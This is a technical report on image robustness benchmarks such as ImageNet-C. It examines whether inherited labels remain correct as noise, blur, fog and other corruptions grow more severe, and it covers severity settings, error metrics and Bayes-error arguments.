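# Label preservation in image corruption and transformation benchmarks

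## What do image corruption and transformation benchmarks test, and what do they assume about labels?

An image robustness benchmark is a collection of altered photographs for testing computer vision models. Its makers take photographs that people have already labelled and use a program to add noise, blur or artificial fog, shift the image sideways, or redraw it in another style. They then measure how often a model still gives the original label. These tests have a practical motive, because cameras shake, lenses ice over, and a model that recognises a bus only in a sharp, well-lit picture is of limited use in a car. In this literature, a robust model is one that keeps its accuracy under such changes.

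The benchmarks score a model's answer for an altered image against the original image's label, even though the annotators never saw the altered version. This is valid only if the label is still correct for the altered image, a property this report calls label preservation. Labels clearly remain correct after mild changes but not after sufficiently severe ones.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Many of these benchmarks descend from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part of it used for an annual competition from 2010 on. Since 2012 this part has had 1,000 fixed classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label, and some of the classes are narrow, such as the 120 for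 breeds of dog.

The labels came about in two steps. The organisers first queried search engines with the name of a class. They then showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, together with a definition of the class, and the workers marked the pictures that contained such an object. Several people voted on each picture, and it entered the dataset only with a convincing majority. The organisers encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or of how many objects they showed, so a label certifies that the object is there and leaves open what else is. The votes are also votes about the original photograph. They carry no information about a blurred copy of it. (Even for the originals the labels are less clean than they once seemed: Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judge about 12% of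 them incorrect.)

An ImageNet classifier gives an image a score for each of 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label, and top-1 error is the share for which it doesn't. The ImageNet competition mainly used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose label is missing from the five highest-ranked classes. The competition has ended, but Volkov and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. A standard classifier cannot output "cannot tell", since it always ranks the same 1,000 classes. Because the validation set has equally many images of each class, a model that guesses without using the image is right about once in a thousand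 times.

### How ImageNet-C is built

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark. It applies fifteen corruptions, which are algorithms that degrade an image, to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four families.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
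|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, an iced lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting and colour, local stretching, low resolution, file compression |

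Each corruption has five preset severity levels, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest). Fifteen corruptions at five levels give 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a level, so that every foggy image has its own fog pattern. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even a "Gaussian noise" image has slight compression damage. Researchers are supposed to train their models on other images and use ImageNet-C only for testing. The benchmark has four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which is why some later work counts nineteen.

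All 75 corrupted copies of a photograph keep the label of the original, called the inherited label. Using it avoids the high cost of collecting new votes on 3.75 million images, and pairing each corrupted image with its clean source allows a controlled comparison. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, note that this one-to-one correspondence is missing from other tests on unfamiliar images. Because the underlying photographs are the same, a fall in accuracy must come from the corruption, not from a harder choice of subjects.

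Later datasets keep the design but change the corruptions. The datasets Wang and colleagues list include one with ten corruptions that look as unlike the original fifteen as possible, another (ImageNet-3DCC) that accounts for the scene's three-dimensional layout, and a third that combines corruptions in pairs. ImageNet-C is still in use. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the large vision model of the same name scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor (lower is better).

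### The definition and the scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Let x be a photograph, y its label, f the classifier and c a corruption. Then

robustness of f = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

where P is the probability, over photographs drawn from the ordinary test distribution, that the prediction for the corrupted image equals the label. They set this against adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that someone could design against a particular classifier. Corruptions are general, and nobody aims them at a model.

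In practice they report errors. For one corruption, write E₁ to E₅ for a model's top-1 error at the five severities and E₀ for its error on clean images. Write A₁ to A₅ and A₀ for the same errors of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

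and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the fifteen CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100 by construction, and a lower value means fewer errors. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others, and without it the hard ones would dominate the average.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it was better on clean images to begin with. The relative corruption error removes that head start by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

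relative CE = ((E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)) / ((A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀))

Its average over the fifteen corruptions is the relative mCE.

For Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich report an average error of 88.6% for AlexNet over the five severities, and a CE of 80 for ResNet-50, a deeper network. A CE of 80 means 80% of AlexNet's error, so ResNet-50's average error must be about 0.80 × 88.6, or 70.9%.

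| | Clean error | Average error under Gaussian noise | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 45.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | about 70.9% | about 47.0 points |

The relative CE is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104 as a percentage, which matches the published value. (The formula in the 2019 paper is unclear about whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. Subtracting it once would give 83, so it should be subtracted at every severity, as Wang and colleagues write it.) ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on noisy images than AlexNet does, but noise increases its error rate slightly more.

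The same thing happens across the whole benchmark, where ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from figures like these that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two generations of networks, and that classifiers reputed to be "superhuman" were "decidedly subhuman". The second conclusion requires some knowledge of how people do on the benchmark's images, whereas the first only compares models with one another on the same images.

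### Where the assumption enters

The definition of robustness compares the classifier's output on c(x), the corrupted image, with y, the label of the original image x. This comparison is valid only if corruption never changes the right answer. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption when they classify corruptions as covariate shift, a change in what the input images look like, rather than concept shift, a change in the relation between images and labels. That description surely fits a light haze. But if fog hides the object completely, the relation between image and label has changed too, and the case no longer fits the definition of covariate shift.

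Hendrycks and Dietterich justify the premise by appealing to human vision. They write that people are "not confused by many forms of corruption such as snow, blur, pixelation", and that people deal easily with new Instagram filters. This is hard to dispute as a general observation, but it refers to many forms of corruption without specifying their strength, whereas the benchmark fixes five strengths for each form. In an appendix that shows a frog under increasing impulse noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range of ImageNet-C corruptions as "negligible to pulverizing", and consider this breadth a merit because it makes the assessment comprehensive. When explaining the division by AlexNet's errors, they also note that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does.

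The paper and its appendices report no test in which people tried to name the objects in ImageNet-C images. The paper cites two experiments from 2017 that compared people with networks on noisy, blurred or distorted pictures, and one found that people did better than even networks trained on the distortion. Both experiments predate ImageNet-C, so they could not have used its settings. Better human performance also wouldn't show that people can reliably recognize the objects, since people can beat a network on images where both mostly fail. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), places the models' relative robustness near AlexNet's level "and therefore below human-level", but gives no human figure for comparison.

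AlexNet's error rates cannot replace the missing test. Its average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so impulse noise is evidently harder for it. But a high error rate would be equally likely if the object were no longer visible in most of the pictures or if AlexNet were bad at recognizing objects through noise that people can easily ignore.

*MNIST-C* (2019) applies fifteen corruptions, several of them modified from ImageNet-C, to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. It requires that a human viewer still perceive the same digit after corruption. Its authors chose a severity for each corruption that reduced model performance while preserving the content, and they checked the results by eye. This is a weak test because they already knew the answers, and ten digits are far easier to check than ImageNet's thousand classes, but it does check the corrupted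 images themselves.

Later papers differ in whether they use severity 5, the strongest setting in ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, excludes it on the grounds that the damage often obscures the target object and makes classification impractical. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies models that adapt to test images as they arrive, reports ImageNet-C results only at severity 5, citing earlier work as precedent. If *SwordBench* is right, results reported only at severity 5 depend heavily on images whose labels are in doubt.

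### Other kinds of transformed image

Corruptions are one family among several, and the others make their own demands on the label.

Some benchmarks test spatial changes. ImageNet-P, a companion dataset by Hendrycks and Dietterich, contains sequences in which a photograph slides, rotates, tilts or changes scale in small steps, as well as sequences of noise, blur and weather. The score depends on how often the model's answer changes during a sequence. Other benchmarks remove photographic texture. Stylized ImageNet repaints ImageNet photographs, while ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R collect sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A further group uses software to give an object a new background, size or position, or to generate a whole picture from the name of a class.

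In detection and segmentation, where a model must also locate the object, the label carried over from the original image is a box or an outline. *COD10K-C* (2026) corrupts pictures of camouflaged objects and scores the overlap between the predicted and the original region. In visual question answering, the label is an answer. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies 19 corruptions at five severities to the images behind multiple-choice questions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which also tests vision-language models, draws attention to a second assumption in such work, that a higher severity always makes an item harder. This assumption concerns difficulty and could hold even if the corruptions did not preserve the labels.

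### A frog under noise

The frog image in the appendix to the ImageNet-C paper illustrates how label preservation can fail. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. If it replaces one pixel in fifty, the picture looks dirty but the frog is still obvious, and a model that answers "teapot" has made a mistake that no person would make. The benchmark is designed to detect such mistakes.

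Now suppose the noise hits every pixel and leaves nothing of the frog. A photograph of a teapot put through the same program also comes out as coloured static, but one picture is still labelled "frog" and the other "teapot", so a model can match the labels only by luck. The settings of a real benchmark lie somewhere between these cases. As the noise grows, a viewer may first lose the species but still see a frog, then see only a greenish lump that could be a leaf, and finally see nothing recognisable. The inherited label stays the same throughout, so a wrong answer counts as heavily against the model at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

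## What does it mean for a label to survive a transformation?

Whether "frog" is still the right label for a picture of pure static depends on what the label is supposed to describe. It is still true that a frog sat in front of the camera, but nobody could tell that from the picture. Work on robustness runs together three different standards:

- The label is true of the scene that the camera recorded.
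- The label is recoverable, meaning that some observer or procedure can infer it from the transformed image.
- The image is human-recognisable, meaning that people name the labelled object correctly under a stated test procedure.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a scene from its image. In its notation, L is the shape, appearance and pose of the objects in the scene, E is conditions such as the lighting and the camera, and X = m_E(L) is the resulting image. The object's class is part of L, and a corruption program changes only how L turns into X, so it can never make a label false of the scene. By this standard alone, ImageNet-C would preserve every correct label at every severity level, and so would a program that painted every photograph black. The other two standards apply to X, which a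 corruption does change, so a corruption can fail them.

### Three hard cases

If a program covers the dog in a photograph with a black square and leaves only lawn visible, the label "dog" is still true of the scene. But people can't tell what is under the square, and any other procedure can at best guess from how often photographs of lawns include dogs.

Papers differ on whether occlusion preserves the label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give occlusion as an example of a change that doesn't affect the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write that covering a small object changes what the image means. Both papers define the right answer through an "oracle", an ideal judge such as a human labeller. The 2018 oracle must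 always name a class, but the 2020 oracle may also declare an image "un-labelable", which is surely the right verdict on the covered dog.

Now suppose that a lead and a kennel are visible beside the square. "Dog" becomes a good guess, and most people would probably give it if a test forced them to choose. They can recover the label to a degree, but only from the surroundings. They would make the same guess from a photograph of an empty kennel, where the label would be wrong. A test that only counts correct names cannot distinguish people who see the dog from people who infer it.

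The last case is a husky so blurred that it could be a wolf. ImageNet has classes for both. People would label the picture correctly if their options were dog, car and chair, but many would not if they had to choose among all 1,000 classes. Whether the image is human-recognisable therefore depends on the options, and also on who takes the test, since a breeder might recognise the posture. Even if no person could supply the label, a network trained on many blurred huskies and wolves might recover it from slight differences in colour that people overlook (LAION-C, a later corruption benchmark, is relevant here).

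The right standard depends on what a benchmark is meant to show. A benchmark meant to show that a model fails where people succeed needs images that people can recognise, while one meant to show that a better model could have avoided a mistake needs images from which the label can be recovered. In either case, it is not enough for the label to be true of the scene.

### Does P(Y|X) stay the same?

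If corruptions are only covariate shift, they change P(X), the probability of encountering a given image, but not P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the image. Wang and colleagues give a typical example of covariate shift: a model trained on images from one hospital does badly on images from another hospital's equipment. They distinguish it from concept shift and from label shift, in which some classes become more or less common.

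*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats the corruptions in ImageNet-C as covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. It compares the internal statistics of a ResNet-50 on clean images with those on 95 corrupted versions (19 corruptions at five levels), and the difference generally grows with severity. This difference measures how unfamiliar the images are to the network, but not whether P(Y|X) has changed.

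A toy example suggests that corruption often changes the probability of a class given the image. Suppose each "image" is a single number drawn from one of two equally likely Gaussian classes, centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.33. A clean observation of 0.5 comes from the +1 class with a probability above 99.9%. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every observation. Among noisy observations of 0.5, only about 56% started in the +1 class. The class probability has changed for the same observation, so this corruption is not covariate shift in the strict sense. With a noise standard deviation of only 0.1, the probability stays above 99.9%.

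The formal claim is a good approximation for mild corruptions but a bad one for severe ones. The relation between the label and the scene never changes, and this seems to be what makes the defence of inherited labels sound plausible.

Eastwood and colleagues use a narrower idea, measurement shift. This is a change, usually in the measuring equipment, after which a model can regain its performance by extracting the same features from the new images as it did from the old. One of their examples is a frog from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They contrast it with an example of concept shift, a dataset in which "desk chair" means different things in two collections of pictures. The frog example is convincing as long as the features are still in the image, but no feature extractor can restore features that static has replaced.

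### The lowest achievable error

Information theory makes this limit precise. Class, photograph and corrupted photograph form a chain in which the corruption program works on the photograph without consulting the class. The data-processing inequality then applies:

I(class; photograph) ≥ I(class; corrupted photograph)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing an image can preserve information about its class or lose it, but cannot add any.

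The same holds for errors. The Bayes classifier is the ideal one that knows all the true probabilities and always picks the most probable class, and its error rate, the Bayes error, is the lowest that any classifier can achieve. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that processing can never lower it. The reason is simple, and it holds for any number of classes. Anyone who has the clean photograph could run the corruption program on it and then apply the best rule for corrupted images, so having the clean photograph cannot be a disadvantage. (The condition about the class matters. If a program put black squares only on photographs labelled "dog", the square would give the answer away.)

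When does the Bayes error stay the same? Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, answer this for two classes. Let d(x) be the probability of meeting image x from class 1 minus the probability of meeting it from class 2. Then

Bayes error = ½ − ½ × (sum of |d(x)| over all images x)

A corruption can turn several originals into the same degraded image, and their values of d are then added before the absolute value is taken. Values of opposite sign cancel, which raises the Bayes error. The error therefore stays the same only if no degraded image could have come both from an original that is more likely to be class 1 and from one that is more likely to be class 2. For example, a blur that wipes out the texture of the grass may discard a lot of information without raising the error, but a blur that makes some huskies and some wolves look identical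 raises it.

This is a strict test of whether a corruption keeps labels recoverable, and in theory Gaussian noise fails it at any strength, because it can turn any image into any other with some tiny probability. What matters in practice is how far the error rises. In the toy example the noise adds its variance to that of the classes, so with added noise of standard deviation s

best possible error = Q( 1 / √(0.33² + s²) )

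where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

| Added noise s | Total spread | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.03 | 31% |

The best rule in every row is to answer +1 if the observation is positive and −1 if it is negative. At s = 2, this rule is right 69% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach, even though every label is still true of its scene. The amount of information lost also varies between observations. A noisy observation of 5 still makes the +1 class about eleven times as likely as the −1 class, while an observation near 0 gives almost no information about the class.

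Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so nobody can calculate the Bayes error of ImageNet-C this way. A real model's error cannot substitute for it, because real models perform worse than the ideal classifier. Turgeman and Tirer demonstrate this gap on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the training and test images, then trained one classifier on the noisy images and another on versions cleaned by a denoising network. Denoising reduced the error, although in theory the benefit should vanish as the number of labelled training images grows without limit. The denoiser cannot have added information about a noisy image's class, so the classifier trained without it must have failed to use some of the information already there.

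Whether an observer can recover a label also depends on what the observer knows about the degradation. Liu and colleagues point out that the minimal error cannot be achieved in practice when the form of the degradation is unknown. When it is known, they recommend training a classifier directly on simulated degraded images. ImageNet-C is for testing only, so the label on a corrupted image may be recoverable by a model trained on that corruption but not by the models the benchmark is meant to test.

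### When a small change alters the class

Besides making an image stop showing its class, a transformation can make it show a different one. A model that keeps its old answer is then wrong, but a benchmark that reuses the original labels would mark it right.

Jacobsen and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. They built a network that can run backwards from its internal representation to an image and is about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18. Its representation contains the 1,000 class scores and other values that play no role in the classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the other values of a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the class probabilities of the first. A similar attack worked on an ordinary ResNet-152, though the scores matched only approximately.

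Those changes can be any size. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether small ones suffice. They used MNIST digits, the only images on which models had become robust to sizeable changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then made the original look more like that digit, within a limit. One version altered as few pixels as possible (about 26 of 784 on average, where it succeeded). The other could alter every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

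Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | not reported |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

By contrast, all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% of them agreed on each of the other two, so the new labels did not come from careless answers.

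The researchers tested a model with a mathematical guarantee on the same items. For 87% of the test digits, its answer was correct and provably would not change if each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, which would be an excellent score on a benchmark with inherited labels. Its answers matched the human labels on 63% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same even when the alteration changes the correct label.

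These alterations were designed to change the class, unlike ordinary noise or fog, so clean switches from one class to another should be much rarer in ImageNet-C. The experiment also used ten digits, not a thousand kinds of object. More generally, though, it shows that changes of the same size can affect a label differently. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways that are equally large when measured pixel by pixel. One turns the bird into a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint to notice. They also prove that a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A severity setting alone is therefore not enough to establish that a label has survived.

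### Corruptions used to change labels on purpose

ImageNet-C assumes that corrupting an image leaves its label unchanged, but one recent benchmark uses the same corruptions to produce wrong labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) presents CILN, a method for creating training data with realistic labelling mistakes, in which hard examples get wrong labels more often than easy ones. CILN applies the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, in their CIFAR-10 version, at severities 1, 3 and 5. Four different classifiers then label each corrupted image, and the average of their predictions becomes its new label, a set of probabilities over the ten classes. The benchmark has 90 settings in total, including some for MNIST and for a table of census records.

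On CIFAR-10, the classifiers' predictions differ from the original labels in 8.3% of cases under the mildest setting and in 75.0% under the most damaging one. Some of the changed predictions look reasonable. As contrast falls, a dog's fur, snout and ears disappear, leaving a dark silhouette that could just as well be a cat. This is a real instance of the blurred husky example. Islam and colleagues define a corruption as a change that degrades an input "while preserving its semantic content", yet they use corruptions to change the most plausible label. The two statements are compatible only if "semantic content" refers to the scene that was photographed, while the most plausible label depends on what is still visible in the image.

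To check whether the original images were already ambiguous, they repeated the procedure using only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before corruption. This reduced the disagreement under frost at severity 1 from 10.1% to 2.8%, so most of it had little to do with the frost. Under glass blur at severity 3, the disagreement fell only slightly, from 64.6% to 61.8%.

It is less clear that the new labels describe what the pictures show. Under Gaussian noise at severity 3, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only about a quarter of the images with that label are frogs. Noisy pictures may resemble frogs in vegetation, but it is at least as likely that networks default to "frog" when they detect a grainy texture. *MNIST-C* gives a reason for caution, because it uses corruptions chosen so that people would still read the same digit, yet Islam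 and colleagues obtain disagreement rates of up to 71.5% with them. Their strongest settings may go beyond the original ones, but classifiers can evidently fail to recognise a digit that a person still reads.

The CILN paper compares its labels with CIFAR-10H, a record of how people labelled the uncorrupted photographs, and finds that mild weather and digital corruptions give the most similar spread of labels. Islam and colleagues warn against treating CIFAR-10H as evidence of how people would label severely corrupted images, so the comparison doesn't settle whether labels survive corruption.

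## How were the severity levels chosen, and what do they do to an image?

Each corruption in ImageNet-C has five severity levels, each defined by a number or set of numbers in a Python program. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the program public, and yamle, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy. The copy computes motion blur differently and accepts other image sizes, but it shows what the other corruptions do to the pixels. The table gives its main settings for full-size images, with pixel values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

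| Corruption | What the number sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the added noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | share of colour values replaced by 0 or 1 | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur | radius of the blurring disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contrast | share of the contrast that remains | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
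| Brightness | amount added to each pixel's brightness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixelation | width of the shrunken image, relative to the original | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| JPEG | quality setting of the compression | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every red, green and blue value in the picture, then clips the results to the range 0 to 1. At level 5, about 19% of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 1. Impulse noise also treats the three colours separately, so replacing 27% of the colour values at level 5 affects about 61% of the pixels in at least one colour. Most of the pixels in the frog image are therefore corrupted at that level, though the image is still well short of pure static.

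Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it. A disk of radius 3 covers 29 pixels, and one of radius 10 covers 317. The larger disk is 21 pixels across, almost a tenth of the width of a standard 224-pixel image. An eye or a beak smaller than that merges into its surroundings.

The contrast corruption moves every colour value towards the average for that colour. At level 5 each value keeps one twentieth of its distance from the average, so the 256 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file shrink to about 13. The picture looks almost uniformly grey, but the change is easier to undo than blur or noise. Stretching the contrast twentyfold would recover a coarse version of the photograph, so the label may well be recoverable too.

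Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again. At level 5, it shrinks an image 224 pixels wide to 56 pixels, so each 4 × 4 block of the enlarged image is a single colour. JPEG compression represents each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds their strengths. Lower quality settings, on a scale that runs to about 100, round more coarsely and make the blocks visible.

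### Where the numbers came from

Hendrycks and Dietterich say they wanted several severity levels because real corruptions vary in intensity. They give no rule for choosing the numbers when they describe the benchmark's design, and their code lists the numbers without explanation. They also report no test of whether people can recognize the corrupted images, so nothing documented links any of the levels to what people can see.

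The severity settings look carefully adjusted, though careful judgement by eye would explain them as well as measurement would. On full-size images, the Gaussian noise grows by roughly half at each level. The adapted code has separate settings for smaller images, and for the 32 × 32 pixel images in CIFAR-10 the noise runs from 0.04 to 0.10. Level 5 on these images is milder than level 2 on full-size ones, presumably because small images have less detail to lose. "Severity 5" therefore means something different in a paper on CIFAR-10-C than in a paper on ImageNet-C.

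### Gaussian noise in decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variation that belongs to the photograph with the variation that the noise adds. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is one way to measure contrast, then

signal-to-noise ratio = 20 × log₁₀(0.25 / standard deviation of the noise)

in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the photograph and the noise vary equally. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a photograph with little contrast, such as a harbour in mist.

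| Level | Noise | Ratio at contrast 0.25 | Ratio at contrast 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | +9.9 dB | +1.9 dB |
| 2 | 0.12 | +6.4 dB | −1.6 dB |
| 3 | 0.18 | +2.9 dB | −5.1 dB |
| 4 | 0.26 | −0.3 dB | −8.3 dB |
| 5 | 0.38 | −3.6 dB | −11.6 dB |

The figures are approximate because they ignore the clipping at 0 and 1. At level 5, the noise has about 2.3 times the power of the ordinary photograph. The misty harbour has a lower signal-to-noise ratio at level 1 than the ordinary photograph has at level 3.

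An object can still be visible when the ratio is negative. Noise varies randomly from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels of an object tend to be alike, so averaging them reduces the noise much more than the object. Averaging over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the noise by four, from 0.38 to 0.095. For shapes large enough to remain after averaging, the ratio rises by 12 dB, to about +8 dB. The result is roughly a picture 56 pixels across with noise between levels 1 and 2. A dog's outline could easily still be visible in it, but the texture of its coat probably would not be, which matters because ImageNet labels dogs by breed.

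### The same level on different corruptions

Fog and contrast corruptions both reduce the photograph's own contrast, so they can be compared directly on that measure. The fog program adds a random cloud pattern and then rescales the result to keep it within range. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, its contrast falls to 40% of the original at level 1 and to 25% at level 5. The contrast corruption leaves less than 25% at level 3, so by this measure it is already stronger than the thickest fog, although the clouds also add shapes that can hide things. Fog levels 3 and 4 add the same amount of cloud and differ only in how rough it is.

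For the elastic transformation, it isn't obvious that level 3 is worse than level 2, because the two levels damage the image in different ways. The program moves three anchor points horizontally and vertically by up to 22 pixels at level 1 and 45 at level 2, which shears and stretches the whole picture. From level 3 on, it moves them by less than 5 pixels and mainly distorts small neighbourhoods.

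In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured such differences by comparing degraded pictures with their originals on the size of the pixel errors (PSNR), on local brightness, contrast and structure (SSIM), and on the response of a neural network's internal features (LPIPS). They covered 19 degradations in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on perceived image quality and 16 that imitate camera or system failures. Within the ImageNet-C family, the levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measures changed only weakly or irregularly from one level to the next. The "Gaussian blur" programs from ImageNet-C and from the image-quality research also differ in strength at the same nominal level.

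Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and publish the measured strength next to them. This is useful for comparing benchmarks, but they state explicitly that the measurements describe distortion, not task difficulty. In a photo of a bird, average pixel error gives a pixel of sky as much weight as a pixel of the bird.

The same severity level can also affect a model's accuracy differently depending on the corruption. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, begins to drop visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but at severity 4 under shot noise. *SwordBench* excludes severity 5 because sample images looked too damaged, which is a plausible but informal judgement.

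### The same level on different photographs

The same corruption at the same level can affect two photographs differently. The brightness corruption adds a constant to each pixel's brightness, defined here as the largest of its red, green and blue values, and caps the result at 1. If a dark photograph shows a cat of brightness 0.15 on a sofa of brightness 0.30, level 5 raises these to 0.65 and 0.80, and the cat may be easier to see. But a white bird of brightness 0.70 against a pale sky of 0.85 can vanish from level 3 on, because both reach 1. The corruption doesn't change hue or saturation, so a red balloon in the same sky would still stand out.

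The overall figure for brightness therefore mixes photographs that the corruption improved with photographs from which it removed the object, so AlexNet's comparatively low average error on this corruption does not guarantee that every label is still correct. The effect of frost also depends partly on chance, because the program overlays a randomly chosen part of a photograph of ice. The severity level does not affect whether the thick crystals cover the animal or the lawn next to it.

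The released files are also lightly JPEG-compressed. The benchmark's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, strongly recommend using these files rather than corrupting images afresh in memory, so that evaluations stay consistent. Compression discards fine detail first, including pixel noise, so the value 0.38 describes the noise before saving, and the file on disk contains somewhat less. In a photograph at contrast level 5, compression may instead remove some of the remaining faint differences. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied their corruptions in memory and warn that this choice can change results, especially for corruptions made of fine detail. A human recognition test meant to validate the published scores should therefore use the released files.

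### Levels set by a model's errors

Later benchmarks do document how they chose their levels. One common method is to adjust a corruption until a reference network makes the desired number of mistakes.

Mintun and colleagues designed ImageNet-C-bar so that its ten corruptions look as unlike the original fifteen as possible. They built 30 candidate corruptions at ten strengths each, then selected ten corruptions with five levels apiece so that a normally trained ResNet-50 would have about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. The averages are close, at 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar and 58.1% on ImageNet-C, but the network's error on single corruptions ranges from about 32% to 85%. The match also holds only for networks trained in the ordinary way. A ResNet-50 trained with patches of Gaussian noise has an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on ImageNet-C-bar.

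Mintun and colleagues aimed for images that people can interpret, which the design of ImageNet-C does not require. But they matched a network's error, which, like AlexNet's, cannot show whether people could interpret the images.

Continuously Changing Corruptions, a test for models that keep adapting to unlabelled images, takes the method further. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) split the five levels into steps of 0.25, starting from 0, and applied two corruptions to every image. They measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5,000 validation images for each combination of corruption types and strengths, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. A test sequence then moves from one corruption to another by weakening the first or strengthening the second, while keeping the expected accuracy near a target of 34%, 17% or 2%.

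This avoids a problem with an earlier test, which strung together the severity-5 images of all fifteen corruptions. The large swings in difficulty made it hard to see how well a model was adapting. The 2% target is a concern for labels, though, because a search for combinations that a network nearly always gets wrong can also select images that nobody could recognize. Randomly cropping the image before corrupting it adds another risk, because the crop can remove the object entirely.

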